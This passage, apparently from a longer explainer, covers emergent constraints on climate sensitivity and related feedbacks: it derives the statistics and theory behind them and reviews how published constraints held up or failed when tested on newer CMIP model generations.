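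Both the warm period and the cold period therefore fit a moderate sensitivity, but only after a large correction. Much of the uncertainty for the Pliocene comes from the Southern Ocean, where proxies are sparse. In simulations where only carbon dioxide increases, that ocean is still warming after thousands of years. Some of its Pliocene warmth may therefore be a slow response to carbon dioxide itself, in which case the correction would remove warming that a modern doubling of carbon dioxide would also eventually cause.

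## How an emergent constraint is built

The standard example of an emergent constraint concerns snow albedo feedback (albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects). Melting snow uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms further. This feedback amplifies global warming over northern land, but it also operates every spring, when scientists can measure it. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, asked whether climate models with a strong feedback in spring also have a strong one under global warming.

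They first split the feedback into three factors:

extra sunlight absorbed per degree = incoming sunlight × (drop in planetary albedo / drop in ground albedo) × (drop in ground albedo per degree)

Hall and Qu treated the first factor as a constant. The second hardly varied between models, since in most of them the planet's albedo drops by half as much as the ground's, to within 10%. The third varied threefold, so they concentrated on it.

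They calculated this third factor twice for each of 17 CMIP3 models. For the future value, they divided the change in the April albedo of northern land between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries by the April warming. For the present value, they divided the difference in albedo between April and May by the difference in temperature. The present value accounted for 92% of the variation in the future one, and the line relating the two had a slope of nearly 1. Snow apparently adjusts to temperature so fast that albedo changes by about the same amount per degree whether the warming takes a month or a century.

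Nearly 20 years of satellite data on albedo, combined with temperatures from a reanalysis, gave the observed spring value of the feedback. Three models came very close to it, eleven had a feedback that was too weak, and three had one that was too strong. The satellites had measured reflected light in only one visible band, and converting this to all wavelengths may have introduced an error that Hall and Qu could not quantify. But for the models with the weakest feedback to be right, the satellite data would have to overstate the drop in albedo from April to May by a factor of two.

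The result also suggested what to fix in the models. In preliminary tests, models with a weak feedback tended to give deep snow too low an albedo, so exposing the ground changed the albedo less. This fits an earlier analysis that attributed 80% of the simulated feedback to the contrast between snow and bare land, and only 20% to snow itself darkening as it warms (cited in Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues, 2012, *Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo*).

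Other emergent constraints have the same form. Each model supplies one value of an observable quantity X and one of a future response Y, and across the models

Y = f(X) + ε

For snow, X is the drop in albedo per degree of warming in spring, Y is the drop per degree under global warming, f is the fitted line, and ε is each model's distance from it. Putting the observed X into f gives an estimate of the real Y. The relationship is "emergent" because each model supplies only one point, so the line appears only when many models are plotted together. Cox (2019), in *Emergent Constraints on Climate-Carbon Cycle Feedbacks*, credits Allen and Ingram with coining the term for climate projections.

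Modellers have traditionally judged a model by how well it simulates today's climate overall. In *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, Hall, Cox and colleagues repeat an unkind comparison of this practice to a beauty contest, because it is unclear how much the usual measures matter for projecting future climate. An emergent constraint identifies one measure that does matter, at least in the models.

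### What has to hold

The models must differ in X by much more than the error in measuring it, or scientists cannot use the observation to tell them apart. Williamson and colleagues note in their review of the method that one proposed constraint on the global cloud feedback is of limited use for this reason. The observed X should also fall well within the range of the models. Otherwise scientists have to extend the line to values of X that no model produces.

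The method therefore depends on models disagreeing. Cox calls this ironic, since its purpose is to reduce that disagreement. If every modelling group tuned its model to the observed X, the spread would disappear and nobody could check the relationship in later models.

The link between X and Y must also be roughly the same in all the models. For example, a nitrogen shortage can stop plants from using extra carbon dioxide, so models with and without a nitrogen cycle may not fall on one line in a constraint on the carbon cycle. The link must hold for the real Earth too, and comparing models with one another cannot establish that.

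A known mechanism makes it more likely that the link is real. Hall and colleagues call a constraint "proposed" if it is only a strong correlation, and "confirmed" if there is evidence of a mechanism behind it. They look for a plausible explanation, then for proof that it is correct in the models, from theory or detailed analysis of the models' output. They also want the correlation to appear in an ensemble that was not used to find it. The snow constraint has passed all three tests. Their example of a proposed constraint is the correlation between ECS and errors in the tropical rain belt, two quantities that each depend on many processes with no obvious connection.

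ECS is generally hard to constrain because many feedbacks contribute to it. With snow, by contrast, X and Y reflect the same process on two timescales.

Finally, there must be enough independent models to make a chance correlation unlikely. To show the danger, Williamson and colleagues replaced the climate models with random number generators, each producing 100 variables, which can be paired in 4,950 ways. With only five "models", standard statistics predict that about 500 of the pairs will have a correlation stronger than 0.8. With 30, practically none will, but about two dozen will still have one stronger than 0.5. Real models produce many more than 100 variables. They also share code, so 30 models contain less information than 30 independent ones would. Some researchers use only one model from each centre, which partly solves the problem of shared code.

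### From fluctuations to sensitivity

Not every constraint has an X that resembles its Y as closely as snow does. Many instead use the theory that a system's natural fluctuations depend on its sensitivity to a lasting push. Williamson and colleagues start from the equation

dV/dt + V/τ = μz

Here V is how far some quantity, such as the planet's temperature, is from its normal value. The disturbance z might be a temporary imbalance in the planet's energy, and μ is how strongly z affects V. The damping term V/τ brings V back towards zero over a time of about τ.

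If z stays constant, V stops changing when V/τ = μz. The final response to each unit of z, which is the sensitivity ξ (xi), is then

ξ = τμ

Now suppose that z varies at random, with no connection between one moment and the next. The random pushes add to the variance of V at a rate of μ²σz², where σz measures their strength, and the damping removes it at a rate of 2σV²/τ. In the long run the two rates are equal, so

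σV = μσz √(τ/2)

The fluctuations also persist. Since new pushes are unrelated to old ones, the correlation between V now and V a year later depends only on the damping. With τ in years, that correlation is

α = e^(−1/τ), and so τ = −1/ln α

Replacing μ with ξ/τ in the formula for σV, and then τ with −1/ln α, gives

ξ = (σV/σz) × √(2τ) = (σV/σz) × √(2/(−ln α))

The sensitivity on the left describes a permanent change, while everything on the right describes short-term fluctuations.

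Both the size of the fluctuations and their persistence matter. If two planets receive the same random pushes, but τ is two years on one and four years on the other, the second is twice as sensitive, but its fluctuations are only 1.4 times as large. They also last longer, with a year-to-year correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.61, and accounting for this persistence gives the other factor of 1.4.

Physicists call this kind of link the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. It holds strictly only for linear systems near equilibrium, and applying it directly to the real climate would usually require much longer records than exist. Emergent constraints instead use the models to calibrate the relationship.

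The same equation helps explain the slope of nearly 1 for snow. If z rises and falls regularly, as sunlight does over the year, then

ξ = (swing in V / swing in z) × √(1 + ω²τ²)

where ω is 2π per year for the seasons. Snow cover reacts within weeks. With a τ of two weeks, the square root is 1.03, so the seasonal response is almost the same as the permanent one. With a τ of four years, which is typical of the ocean's surface layer, it is about 25, and the seasons alone reveal little unless scientists also know τ.

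Forests also respond slowly, but Cox and others found a way to constrain how much carbon tropical land will lose per degree of warming. Nobody can measure the stored carbon directly from year to year, but carbon dioxide builds up faster in the air in years when the tropics are warm. This shows how the flow of carbon responds to temperature, which is μ in the equation. If τ is similar in all the models, those with a larger μ should lose more carbon in the long run, and they did. The models' losses ranged from 29 to 133 billion tonnes of carbon per degree, with dieback of the Amazon rainforest at the upper end. The constraint gave an estimate of 53 ± 17 billion tonnes per degree.

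### A climate sensitivity near 2.8°C

In *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018) applied this theory to ECS. They looked at how temperature fluctuates around the warming trend rather than at the trend itself, because Kiehl had found that models with very different sensitivities can all match the trend.

They treated the planet as a single box with heat capacity C, a random energy imbalance Q and a feedback parameter λ, which is negative:

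C dT/dt = Q + λT

This is the earlier equation with μ = 1/C and τ = −C/λ. The sensitivity ξ is therefore −1/λ, and multiplying it by F2x, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, gives the ECS:

ECS = √2 × (F2x/σQ) × Ψ, with Ψ = σT/√(−ln α)

The heat capacity has dropped out, so its unknown effective value does not matter. Ψ (psi) can be calculated from a temperature record alone. The ratio F2x/σQ cannot be observed, because F2x is not measurable in the real world and satellite records of the energy imbalance are too short. But the ratio was only weakly correlated with ECS across the models, so Cox and colleagues used its average, about 8.7, which implies a slope of 12.2 for ECS against Ψ.

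They took one CMIP5 model from each of 16 centres and calculated Ψ from annual global temperatures between 1880 and 2016. They isolated the fluctuations by subtracting the linear trend within a moving 55-year window. The more sensitive models had larger values of Ψ, and the fitted slope of ECS against Ψ was 12.1. The observed Ψ was 0.13, which put ECS at 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The probability of an ECS above 4.5°C was less than 1%. Other temperature datasets, and all 39 model runs instead of 16, gave similar results.

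The agreement between the slopes of 12.2 and 12.1 may be weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the slopes agreed best at the chosen window width of 55 years. The best estimate barely depended on the width, but the uncertainty did, and it was smallest at 55 years. Cox and colleagues suggest that this width best separates the trend from the fluctuations. That may be right, but choosing it makes the published range look more certain than it is.

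The other problem is that the fitted line does not pass through zero, as it should if ECS is proportional to Ψ, as the theory says. With a slope of 12.2 and an intercept of zero, a Ψ of 0.13 would mean an ECS of 1.6°C. The theory gave a reason to expect a relationship, but the figure of 2.8°C comes from the models.

A single box is also too simple, because the deep ocean warms much more slowly than the surface. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), in *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, repeated the derivation with a second box for the deep ocean, and again with heat diffusing downwards through continuous water. ECS was still nearly proportional to Ψ for parameter values that fit the CMIP5 models. Adding the second box divides the predicted slope by the share of the warming that happens quickly, about 0.6 in those models, which would raise the slope from 12 to about 20. A line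 through zero with that slope gives an ECS of 2.6°C for the observed Ψ, much closer to the published estimate. The near-perfect match with the one-box slope was therefore probably partly luck.

In *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018) raise the more basic objection that Ψ mainly measures the response to forcings such as greenhouse gases and volcanoes, not natural variability. They also find that the constraint depends on which models are included, and conclude that it does not narrow the uncertainty in ECS.

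Simulations without any changes in forcing offer one way to test this. Williamson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between Ψ and ECS in such runs, against 0.77 in the historical ones. The relationship therefore doesn't depend entirely on forcing, but without changes in forcing it has a different slope and accounts for 46% of the variation in ECS instead of 59%. Some forcing evidently remains after the trend is removed, so the result relies on the models having roughly the right forcing history as well as the right fluctuations.

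### From a line to a range

The estimate of Y has at least two sources of error. The models are scattered around the line, and the observation of X is uncertain. If the line is Y = a + bX, both errors follow normal distributions and they are independent, then

mean = a + bX

variance = σf² + b²σO²

where σf is the uncertainty around the line and σO is the error in the observed X. The measurement error is multiplied by the slope because a steep line turns a small error in X into a large one in Y.

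In an invented example, a constraint on ECS has a = 1, b = 15 and σf = 0.5, and the observed X is 0.13 ± 0.02. The mean is 1 + 15 × 0.13 = 2.95°C. The variance is 0.5² + (15 × 0.02)² = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Taking the square root gives an ECS of 2.95 ± 0.58°C. A perfect measurement of X would reduce the uncertainty only to 0.5°C.

Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, refitted the line of Cox and colleagues and obtained a = 1.23, b = 12.06 and σf = 0.59, with an error of 0.016 in the observed Ψ. From these values, the formulas give 2.80 ± 0.62°C, which matches the published 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4°C.

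Cox and colleagues say that their constraint reduces the uncertainty in ECS by about 60%, but that is relative to the IPCC's likely range at the time, 1.5 to 4.5°C. The ECS values of their 16 models already varied less than that, with a mean of 3.3°C and a standard deviation of 0.85°C, so the constraint narrows the models' own spread by only about a quarter. Its larger effect is to lower the estimate by half a degree.

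The uncertainty around the line, σf, grows with distance from the average X, because a few models cannot determine the line exactly. With 16 models, σf is larger than the models' scatter about the line by 3% at the average X and by 15% two standard deviations away. It is larger still outside the models' range, where the relationship may not be a straight line. A curve sometimes matches the theory better, but estimating it takes more models.

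All of this assumes that the real Earth would deviate from the line just as another model would. Williamson and Sansom consider that assumption indefensible. It would hold only if, apart from the value of X, we knew of nothing that distinguished the real climate from the models. If scientists can name even one process that affects Y and that all the models lack or get wrong in the same way, the usual range is too narrow.

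They propose treating the models' line as evidence about the real one, without assuming that the two are identical. The real slope and intercept may differ from the fitted ones, and the real Earth may lie further from the line than the models typically do. In the simplest version, this adds another term to the variance, σR². Setting σR to 0.5 in the invented case gives:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance |
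|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the line | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Measurement of X | (15 × 0.02)² | 0.09 |
| Difference between the Earth and the models | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0.59 |

The uncertainty rises from 0.58 to 0.77, which raises the probability of an ECS above 4°C from about 4% to 9%. Adding the same uncertainty to the real case would widen the 66% range from 2.2–3.4°C to about 2.0–3.6°C.

σR cannot be measured, so researchers have to choose it according to how much they trust the physical argument. In the published version of their paper, Williamson and Sansom report that the ranges of several ECS constraints widen only slightly if that trust is high. Someone who doubts the mechanism would choose a larger σR and learn little from the constraint. Having to choose σR makes this disagreement visible, which a standard regression does not, but it does not settle who is right.

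### Errors in the models' own values

A model's X can also contain an error. If X comes from a single simulation of limited length, part of its value is internal variability. Such random errors spread the points horizontally and make the fitted line too flat, an effect called regression dilution.

The fitted slope shrinks by a factor of

σX² / (σX² + σI²)

where σX is the true spread of X between models and σI is the random error in each model's value. In the invented case, suppose that σX is 0.04, σI is 0.02 and the average X is 0.17. The factor is then 0.8, so a true slope of 15 appears as 12. Since the line still passes through the average of the models, the estimate for an observed X of 0.13 rises from 2.95 to 3.07°C. Dilution pulls an estimate towards the average of the ensemble, and more strongly the further the observation is from it. It also raises the intercept when X and the slope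 are positive, which may be part of the reason that the line for Ψ misses zero.

Researchers can average several runs of each model to reduce the error, or use a regression that allows for errors in both X and Y. A third method treats each model's true X as unknown and estimates it together with the regression line. The real climate is also a single run, so Williamson and colleagues describe methods that add internal variability to the error in the observed X.

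### Combining several constraints

Researchers have proposed well over a dozen constraints on ECS. Those that use clouds tend to give 3.5 to 4.1°C, while those that use temperature give less. Combining constraints narrows the range much less when their errors are correlated. Averaging two estimates that are each uncertain by 0.6°C gives an uncertainty of 0.42°C if their errors are independent, but 0.57°C if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

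The errors probably are related. The CMIP5 models differ in ECS mainly because they differ in how clouds' reflection of sunlight changes with warming, so almost anything that correlates with ECS also correlates with this cloud feedback. Williamson and colleagues cite an analysis that found this for observables as different as the mixing of air above tropical oceans, the height of low clouds and Ψ. Several constraints may therefore be indirect measures of the same feedback. If so, their different estimates of ECS could come from errors in the observations, or from the real Earth not following one or more of the lines.

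In 2020 Bretherton and Caldwell published two ways of combining constraints, which Williamson and colleagues summarise. Both fit a single multivariate normal distribution to the models' values for ECS and all the observables. Method C accounts for correlations between the constraints, so closely related ones don't each count in full. With many constraints and few models, these correlations are hard to estimate, and the calculation has to be stabilised artificially. Method U ignores the correlations and uses a smaller set of constraints that the researchers regard as confirmed.

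Both methods can also correct for overconfidence by reducing the ratio of explained to unexplained variance. A correlation of 0.77, for instance, explains 59% of the variance and leaves 41%, a ratio of about 1.5. Halving the ratio lowers the correlation to 0.65, and a perfect measurement of X would then narrow the models' spread by 24% instead of 36%. The size of the reduction is a matter of judgement, as with σR.

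Renoult and colleagues reversed the usual regression to combine evidence from the ice age and the Pliocene. They predicted temperature change from ECS, which let them use the result from one period as the starting assumption for the other. However, unless the correlation is perfect, this gives a different line from predicting ECS from temperature change, so their estimates are not directly comparable with those from the usual method. Their method also assumes that the errors are independent, which is more plausible for a cold and a warm climate than for two measures of present-day cloud.

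## What happened to emergent constraints when new models arrived

Researchers find an emergent constraint by looking for correlations in one set of models, so a new set can show whether a correlation arose by chance. Each CMIP generation has tested the constraints found in earlier ones, and most of the constraints on ECS did badly.

### How many correlations chance produces

To judge whether a correlation r across M models could be a coincidence, statisticians calculate

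t = r × √((M − 2) / (1 − r²))

and look up how often two unrelated quantities would give a t at least that large. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.6, t is 3.18 and the probability is about 0.5%. That is reassuring for a single pair of variables. But 100 unrelated variables form 4,950 pairs, and about 25 of those will have a correlation stronger than 0.6 by luck.

Researchers searching for constraints on ECS compare each candidate variable only with ECS, so 100 candidates would produce about 0.5 false matches on average. But a CMIP archive offers far more than 100 candidates, because researchers can average each variable over any region, season or height.

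Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, deliberately ran such a search. They took 48 variables from 28 CMIP5 models and calculated the mean, year-to-year variability and seasonal swing of each for many latitude bands, seasons and heights. This gave 41,741 quantities to correlate with ECS. They then replaced the ECS values with random numbers, repeated the search 1,000 times and counted the correlations stronger than 0.7. By the formula above, chance should produce one or two per search on average. But many of the quantities are closely related, so random numbers that correlate with the temperature at one height will often correlate with it at neighbouring heights. The count therefore varies widely from one search to the next.

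The real ECS values produced more strong correlations than 95% of the random searches, but this excess practically disappeared when Caldwell and colleagues allowed for close relatives among the 28 models. Related models have similar climates and similar ECS values, but the random searches gave them unrelated values, which made chance correlations look rarer than they are. Removing a few of the closest relatives hardly changed the number of strong correlations, so the ensemble contained about 24 independent models, and with 24 models the number barely exceeded chance. In a more careful test, Caldwell and colleagues combined the models mathematically into independent ones. The number of strong correlations then stayed within the range of chance however many independent models they assumed, so luck could explain how well any of the 41,741 quantities predicted ECS.

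Some of these correlations may still be real predictors, since weak but real relationships are hard to tell from accidental ones in a search this large. If a physical argument led someone to test one particular quantity, the simple formula for t applies. If someone found the correlation first and explained it afterwards, its significance depends on how many other quantities they tried, which usually nobody knows. Five attempts at the 5% level carry a 23% risk of at least one false match. Testing the correlation on a new ensemble avoids this problem, because the number of attempts on the old models no longer matters.

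### Five older constraints on CMIP5

*Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2017) examined 19 proposed constraints. Of the five that were proposed before the CMIP5 data were available, four failed on the newer models.

One of the four used the size of the seasonal temperature cycle. Its correlation with ECS was 0.4 in CMIP1, −0.36 in CMIP3 and 0.35 in CMIP5. Two others used the relative humidity in two small regions of the tropical atmosphere, chosen because the correlation with ECS was strongest there in CMIP3. In CMIP5 the correlation disappeared from one region. Near the other, it was weaker and appeared closer to the ground.

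The fourth constraint used the energy balance of the southern hemisphere. The rationale was that models with too little cloud over the Southern Ocean could gain more as the climate warmed, which would reduce their ECS. Later work traced much of the correlation to subtropical clouds, and found the connection with the Southern Ocean only in models whose subtropical clouds reflected too much sunlight. Most CMIP3 models had this fault, but only half of the CMIP5 models did. The connection seems to have been a side effect of tuning, since a model with too much cloud in one region can match the planet's energy balance by having too little in another.

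The constraint that passed, Volodin's from 2008, uses the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. Volodin argued that warming would reduce cloud in the same way that cloud thins towards the warmer waters of the tropics. Caldwell and colleagues find this dubious, because winds also affect where clouds form.

They also devised a test that needs no new models. Differences in ECS between models are approximately a sum of contributions, T₁, T₂ and so on, from the forcing and from each feedback. The correlation of X with ECS can therefore be split up in the same way:

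corr(X, ECS) = Σ (σⱼ / σECS) × corr(X, Tⱼ)

where σⱼ is the spread of contribution Tⱼ between models and σECS is the spread of ECS. If a constraint is supposed to work through low clouds, most of its correlation should come from the term for sunlight reflected by clouds.

Based on this test and the changes of ensemble, Caldwell and colleagues considered four of the 19 constraints credible and six not credible. They could not decide about three, including the temperature constraint of Cox and colleagues. The remaining six had no explanation clear enough to test. All four credible constraints involved low tropical clouds and pointed to a relatively high ECS.

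These verdicts were tentative because a few models could change a result. When Caldwell and colleagues added models they had initially excluded for technical reasons, the correlation for one low-cloud constraint weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and the correlation for another rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

### Eleven constraints on CMIP6

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, recalculating 11 published constraints for both CMIP5 and CMIP6. In the table, "explained" is the share of the variation in ECS that X accounts for, and p is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong if X and ECS were unrelated. The ECS estimates have 66% ranges.

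| Observable X | Explained, CMIP5 | Explained, CMIP6 | p, CMIP6 | ECS, CMIP5 (°C) | ECS, CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal response of low cloud to sea temperature | 5% | 62% | <0.0001 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |
| Cloud cover, tropics against southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% | 0.006 | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
| Mixing of tropical air, small and large scales combined | 41% | 16% | 0.014 | 3.42 ± 0.65 | 3.67 ± 1.06 |
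| Response of low-cloud reflection to sea temperature | 38% | 12% | 0.036 | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Mixing of tropical air, small scale | 13% | 12% | 0.040 | 3.07 ± 0.73 | 3.48 ± 1.07 |
| Humidity north and south of the equator in the Pacific | 24% | 6% | 0.13 | 3.88 ± 0.75 | 4.15 ± 1.10 |
| Errors in tropical humidity at different heights | 8% | 5% | 0.19 | 3.30 ± 0.88 | 3.77 ± 1.35 |
| Mixing of tropical air, large scale | 28% | 3% | 0.28 | 3.65 ± 0.64 | 3.77 ± 1.06 |
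| Temperature fluctuations (Ψ) | 31% | 1% | 0.54 | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Southern edge of the tropical air circulation | 18% | <1% | 0.68 | 2.97 ± 0.75 | 3.75 ± 1.11 |
| Excess rain south of the equator in the Pacific | 33% | <1% | 0.82 | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |

Eight of the 11 emergent constraints were significant at the 5% level in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6, but only three in both. The constraint based on humidity at different heights changed sign. Schlund and colleagues point out that five out of 11 is still far more than chance would produce. The p values are probably too low, though, because their calculation treats related models as independent. *Reply to Peter Caldwell (Referee)* (Schlund, 2020) quotes Caldwell's comment that the skill of most of the constraints "collapses when faced with new data".

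A statistically significant constraint may still narrow the models' spread in ECS very little. If X accounts for 18% of the variation in ECS, even a perfect measurement of X narrows the spread by only 9%. Four of the five constraints that were significant in CMIP6 narrow it by no more than that. On average, the ECS ranges were 51% wider than in CMIP5. Some of the widening comes from the larger spread of ECS in CMIP6, and the rest from the weaker relationships. The best estimates also rose, by 12% on average, because many models had become more sensitive without a matching change in X.

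The only constraint that remained strong in CMIP6 was one that Zhai and others proposed in 2015. It explained 38% of the variation in ECS across the original selection of CMIP5 models, but only 5% after Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models. Anyone testing it then would have rejected it, yet in CMIP6 it explained 62%. A sample of a few dozen models can therefore hide a relationship as well as create a false one.

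### Why so many weakened

Some of the constraints were probably coincidences from the start. Schlund and colleagues also propose that the physical link was real but became less important. In CMIP5, models differed in ECS mainly because of low clouds over the subtropical ocean, and most of the constraints measured something related to those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean added a large new source of disagreement.

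For example, suppose that X has a correlation of 0.8 with the contribution of subtropical clouds to ECS and none with anything else that affects ECS. Its correlation with ECS is then 0.8 times the square root of the share of the variation in ECS that those clouds account for. If that share is 80%, the correlation is 0.8 × √0.8 = 0.72. If newer models disagree more about other processes and the share falls to 30%, the correlation drops to 0.8 × √0.3 = 0.44. X then explains 19% of the variation in ECS instead of 51%, even though its correlation with the contribution of subtropical clouds is still 0.8.

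Schlund and colleagues conclude that such constraints are better understood as constraints on a particular process than on ECS. They also think the older models may have made the constraints look too precise by leaving out processes that matter in the real world. They may be right, but newer models can also disagree because of errors. Much of the high ECS in CESM2, one of the most sensitive CMIP6 models, came from an outdated limit on ice crystals, and an error like this weakens a correlation without being evidence about the real climate. A constraint that fails on new models has lost support, but errors in those models may be part of the reason it failed.

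### Testing a mechanism inside one model

The mixing constraints in the table come from a 2014 study by Sherwood and others, who proposed a mechanism for them. Air near the sea surface holds about 7 to 8% more water vapour for each degree of warming, but global evaporation increases by only about 2%. Shallow air currents carry some of the moisture up out of the layer where low clouds form. If these currents stay equally strong as the climate warms, they remove moisture faster than evaporation replaces it, and the clouds thin. Models with more shallow mixing today should therefore lose more low cloud and have a higher ECS.

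Hundreds of things change at once in a new CMIP generation, so researchers can't tell from a weaker correlation which link in such a chain has failed. A perturbed-parameter ensemble allows a more controlled test, because researchers know exactly which settings they changed and can run far more versions of the model. Caldwell and colleagues cite a 2016 ensemble by Kamae and others in which mixing explained the differences in low-cloud feedback between versions, but not the differences in ECS. The proposed mechanism therefore seemed to hold for low clouds, while other feedbacks determined the differences in total ECS. Schlund and colleagues suspected the same pattern in CMIP6.

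Caldwell and colleagues counted the result against the combined mixing constraint, which they judged not credible. But the constraint stayed significant in CMIP6, while its large-scale part, which they had judged credible, did not. Judging a constraint's credibility therefore can't replace testing it on new models, or the reverse. Relationships found in versions of one model often fail across different models. For example, a 2006 study used the seasonal-cycle constraint in a perturbed-parameter ensemble, but the constraint's correlation with ECS changed sign across CMIP generations.

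### The temperature constraint and its failed assumption

The constraint of Cox and colleagues, which had put ECS at 2.8°C, lost almost all its explanatory power in CMIP6. Because it rested on an explicit theory, some of the original team could check each assumption, which they did in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024).

Critics had already disputed the assumptions in 2018 that a single box can represent the planet and that subtracting a moving trend removes the response to greenhouse gases and volcanoes. Better ways of removing that response slightly weakened the relationship. Cox and colleagues accepted that some of the response remains but argued that this helped them because, if every model receives the same push from a volcano, the more sensitive models respond more strongly and can be ranked by sensitivity. On the single-box assumption,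 Williamson and colleagues rely on their earlier result for a planet with a deep ocean, but Schlund and colleagues cite an analysis by Annan and others in which the relationship is no longer linear once a deep ocean is included.

According to Williamson and colleagues, neither of these assumptions explains the failure in CMIP6. The theory predicts

Ψ = ECS × σQ / (√2 × F2x)

where Ψ measures the temperature fluctuations, σQ is the strength of the random pushes that cause them and F2x is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Ψ can stand in for ECS only if σQ is unrelated to ECS. Otherwise, a model with twice the sensitivity but half the random pushes would have exactly the same Ψ. The correlation between σQ and ECS was only −0.09 in 15 CMIP5 models, but −0.58 in 33 CMIP6 models. In CMIP6, more sensitive models tend to have weaker random pushes, which hides their sensitivity. The correlation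 between Ψ and ECS fell from 0.66 to 0.31, and even 0.31 was somewhat lucky. Many models had several historical runs, and when Williamson and colleagues picked one for each model at random, the average correlation was 0.18.

Dividing Ψ by σQ brought back a highly significant correlation in both generations, and Williamson and colleagues conclude that the theory still holds. But this evidence is partly circular. They could not measure σQ directly, so they calculated it from

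σQ = σT × √(−2λC)

where σT is the size of the fluctuations and C the heat capacity. They took λ from the same quadrupled-CO₂ run that gives each model's ECS. Since Ψ is σT/√(−ln α), with α the year-to-year correlation, dividing it by σQ leaves

Ψ/σQ = 1 / √(2λC × ln α)

The size of the fluctuations cancels out, and λ replaces it. ECS is −F2x/λ, so both sides of the new comparison contain λ and would be somewhat correlated even if fluctuations carried no information about sensitivity.

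A separate experiment gives the diagnosis better support. Williamson and colleagues imitated every CMIP model with a simple energy-balance model. When each imitation had its own σQ, the correlations between Ψ and ECS were similar to those in the full models. When all the imitations shared the same σQ, the correlation for CMIP6 was much stronger than in the full CMIP6 models. Differences in σQ therefore seem large enough to account for the failure, although here too the σQ values were fitted to each model's fluctuations.

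This diagnosis does not make the constraint usable again, because nobody knows how to measure σQ for the real Earth precisely enough, and Williamson and colleagues leave open why it became related to ECS in CMIP6. The estimate of 2.8°C is close to the IPCC's 3°C and may be about right, but the CMIP6 models no longer support the argument that led to it.

### Snow, winds and rain

Constraints on narrower quantities have a better record. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found that the snow constraint was as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier generations. A similar constraint for sea ice held but was slightly weaker. In a 2020 talk on the same work, Thackeray and colleagues linked this to larger errors in simulated ice thickness. Both relationships held even though the models' climate sensitivity had changed substantially,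 which they take as a sign of a real physical cause.

Modellers had known since 2006 which measurement to improve, yet the models disagreed about the snow feedback as much as before. Many models had improved, but a few outliers that simulated snow cover or albedo poorly kept the spread wide.

*Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate* (Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues, 2021) reports what happened to three constraints on winds and regional rainfall in the CMIP6 models. The first, which links the present latitude of the southern hemisphere's jet stream to how far it will shift towards the pole, held and remained useful. The second links large standing waves in the air over the Pacific and North America to future changes in wind and rainfall over North America. It also held, but the CMIP6 models simulate the waves better, so measuring them now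 does little to distinguish between projections. The third, which used El Niño's present effect on Californian rainfall to predict how that rainfall will change, did not hold.

Simpson and colleagues call CMIP6 only a partial out-of-sample test, because 22 of its models are direct successors of models in CMIP5. A constraint found in CMIP5 could hold in CMIP6 partly because the newer models reuse code from the older ones.

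The results for global rainfall were poor. In *The Global-Mean Precipitation Response to CO2-Induced Warming in CMIP6 Models*, Pendergrass reports that rainfall increases by an average of 2.5% per degree of warming, with models ranging from 2.1 to 3.1%. One constraint on this increase, based on how strongly water vapour absorbs sunlight in clear skies, weakened in CMIP6. Pendergrass argues that another, based on the heat that low clouds send down to the surface, does not apply to global rainfall.

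### What the survivors have in common

Constraints with strong correlations in CMIP5 did somewhat better in CMIP6. Of the eight ECS constraints that were significant in CMIP5, only the three with the strongest correlations stayed significant in CMIP6. But the strongest constraint in CMIP6 had been the weakest in CMIP5.

A convincing explanation was a less reliable guide than expected to whether a constraint would hold in new models. Schlund and colleagues tested three of the four constraints that Caldwell and colleagues had considered credible. Two were significant in CMIP6, though one of these had not been significant in CMIP5. Of seven other constraints that both groups examined, three were significant in CMIP6, including one that had not been in CMIP5. These are too few constraints to show that the earlier verdicts had any predictive value. Volodin's cloud constraint has held in three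 generations of models without a satisfactory explanation, while the constraint of Cox and colleagues failed despite having an explicit theory. The theory was still useful because researchers could check it afterwards.

The clearest pattern is that X and Y describe the same process on two timescales. This is true of snow and sea ice, and the jet stream constraint also compares a feature's present state with its own future change. The strongest ECS constraint in CMIP6 comes close, since it measures how low cloud responds to sea temperature over the seasons, and the same response over a century is a large part of what separates the models. (The rule has exceptions: the low-cloud constraint that weakened from −0.63 to −0.29 was of this kind too.)

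Reliable constraints tend to cover only a small part of the problem. Thackeray and colleagues estimate the combined feedback from northern snow and sea ice at 0.25 ± 0.05 watts per square metre per degree. With the IPCC's central estimate of λ, a change of 0.05 would move ECS by only about 0.15°C. ECS matters more to governments, but it depends on many processes, and a measure of one loses its value when the models start to disagree about another.

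### Judging a constraint by its predictions

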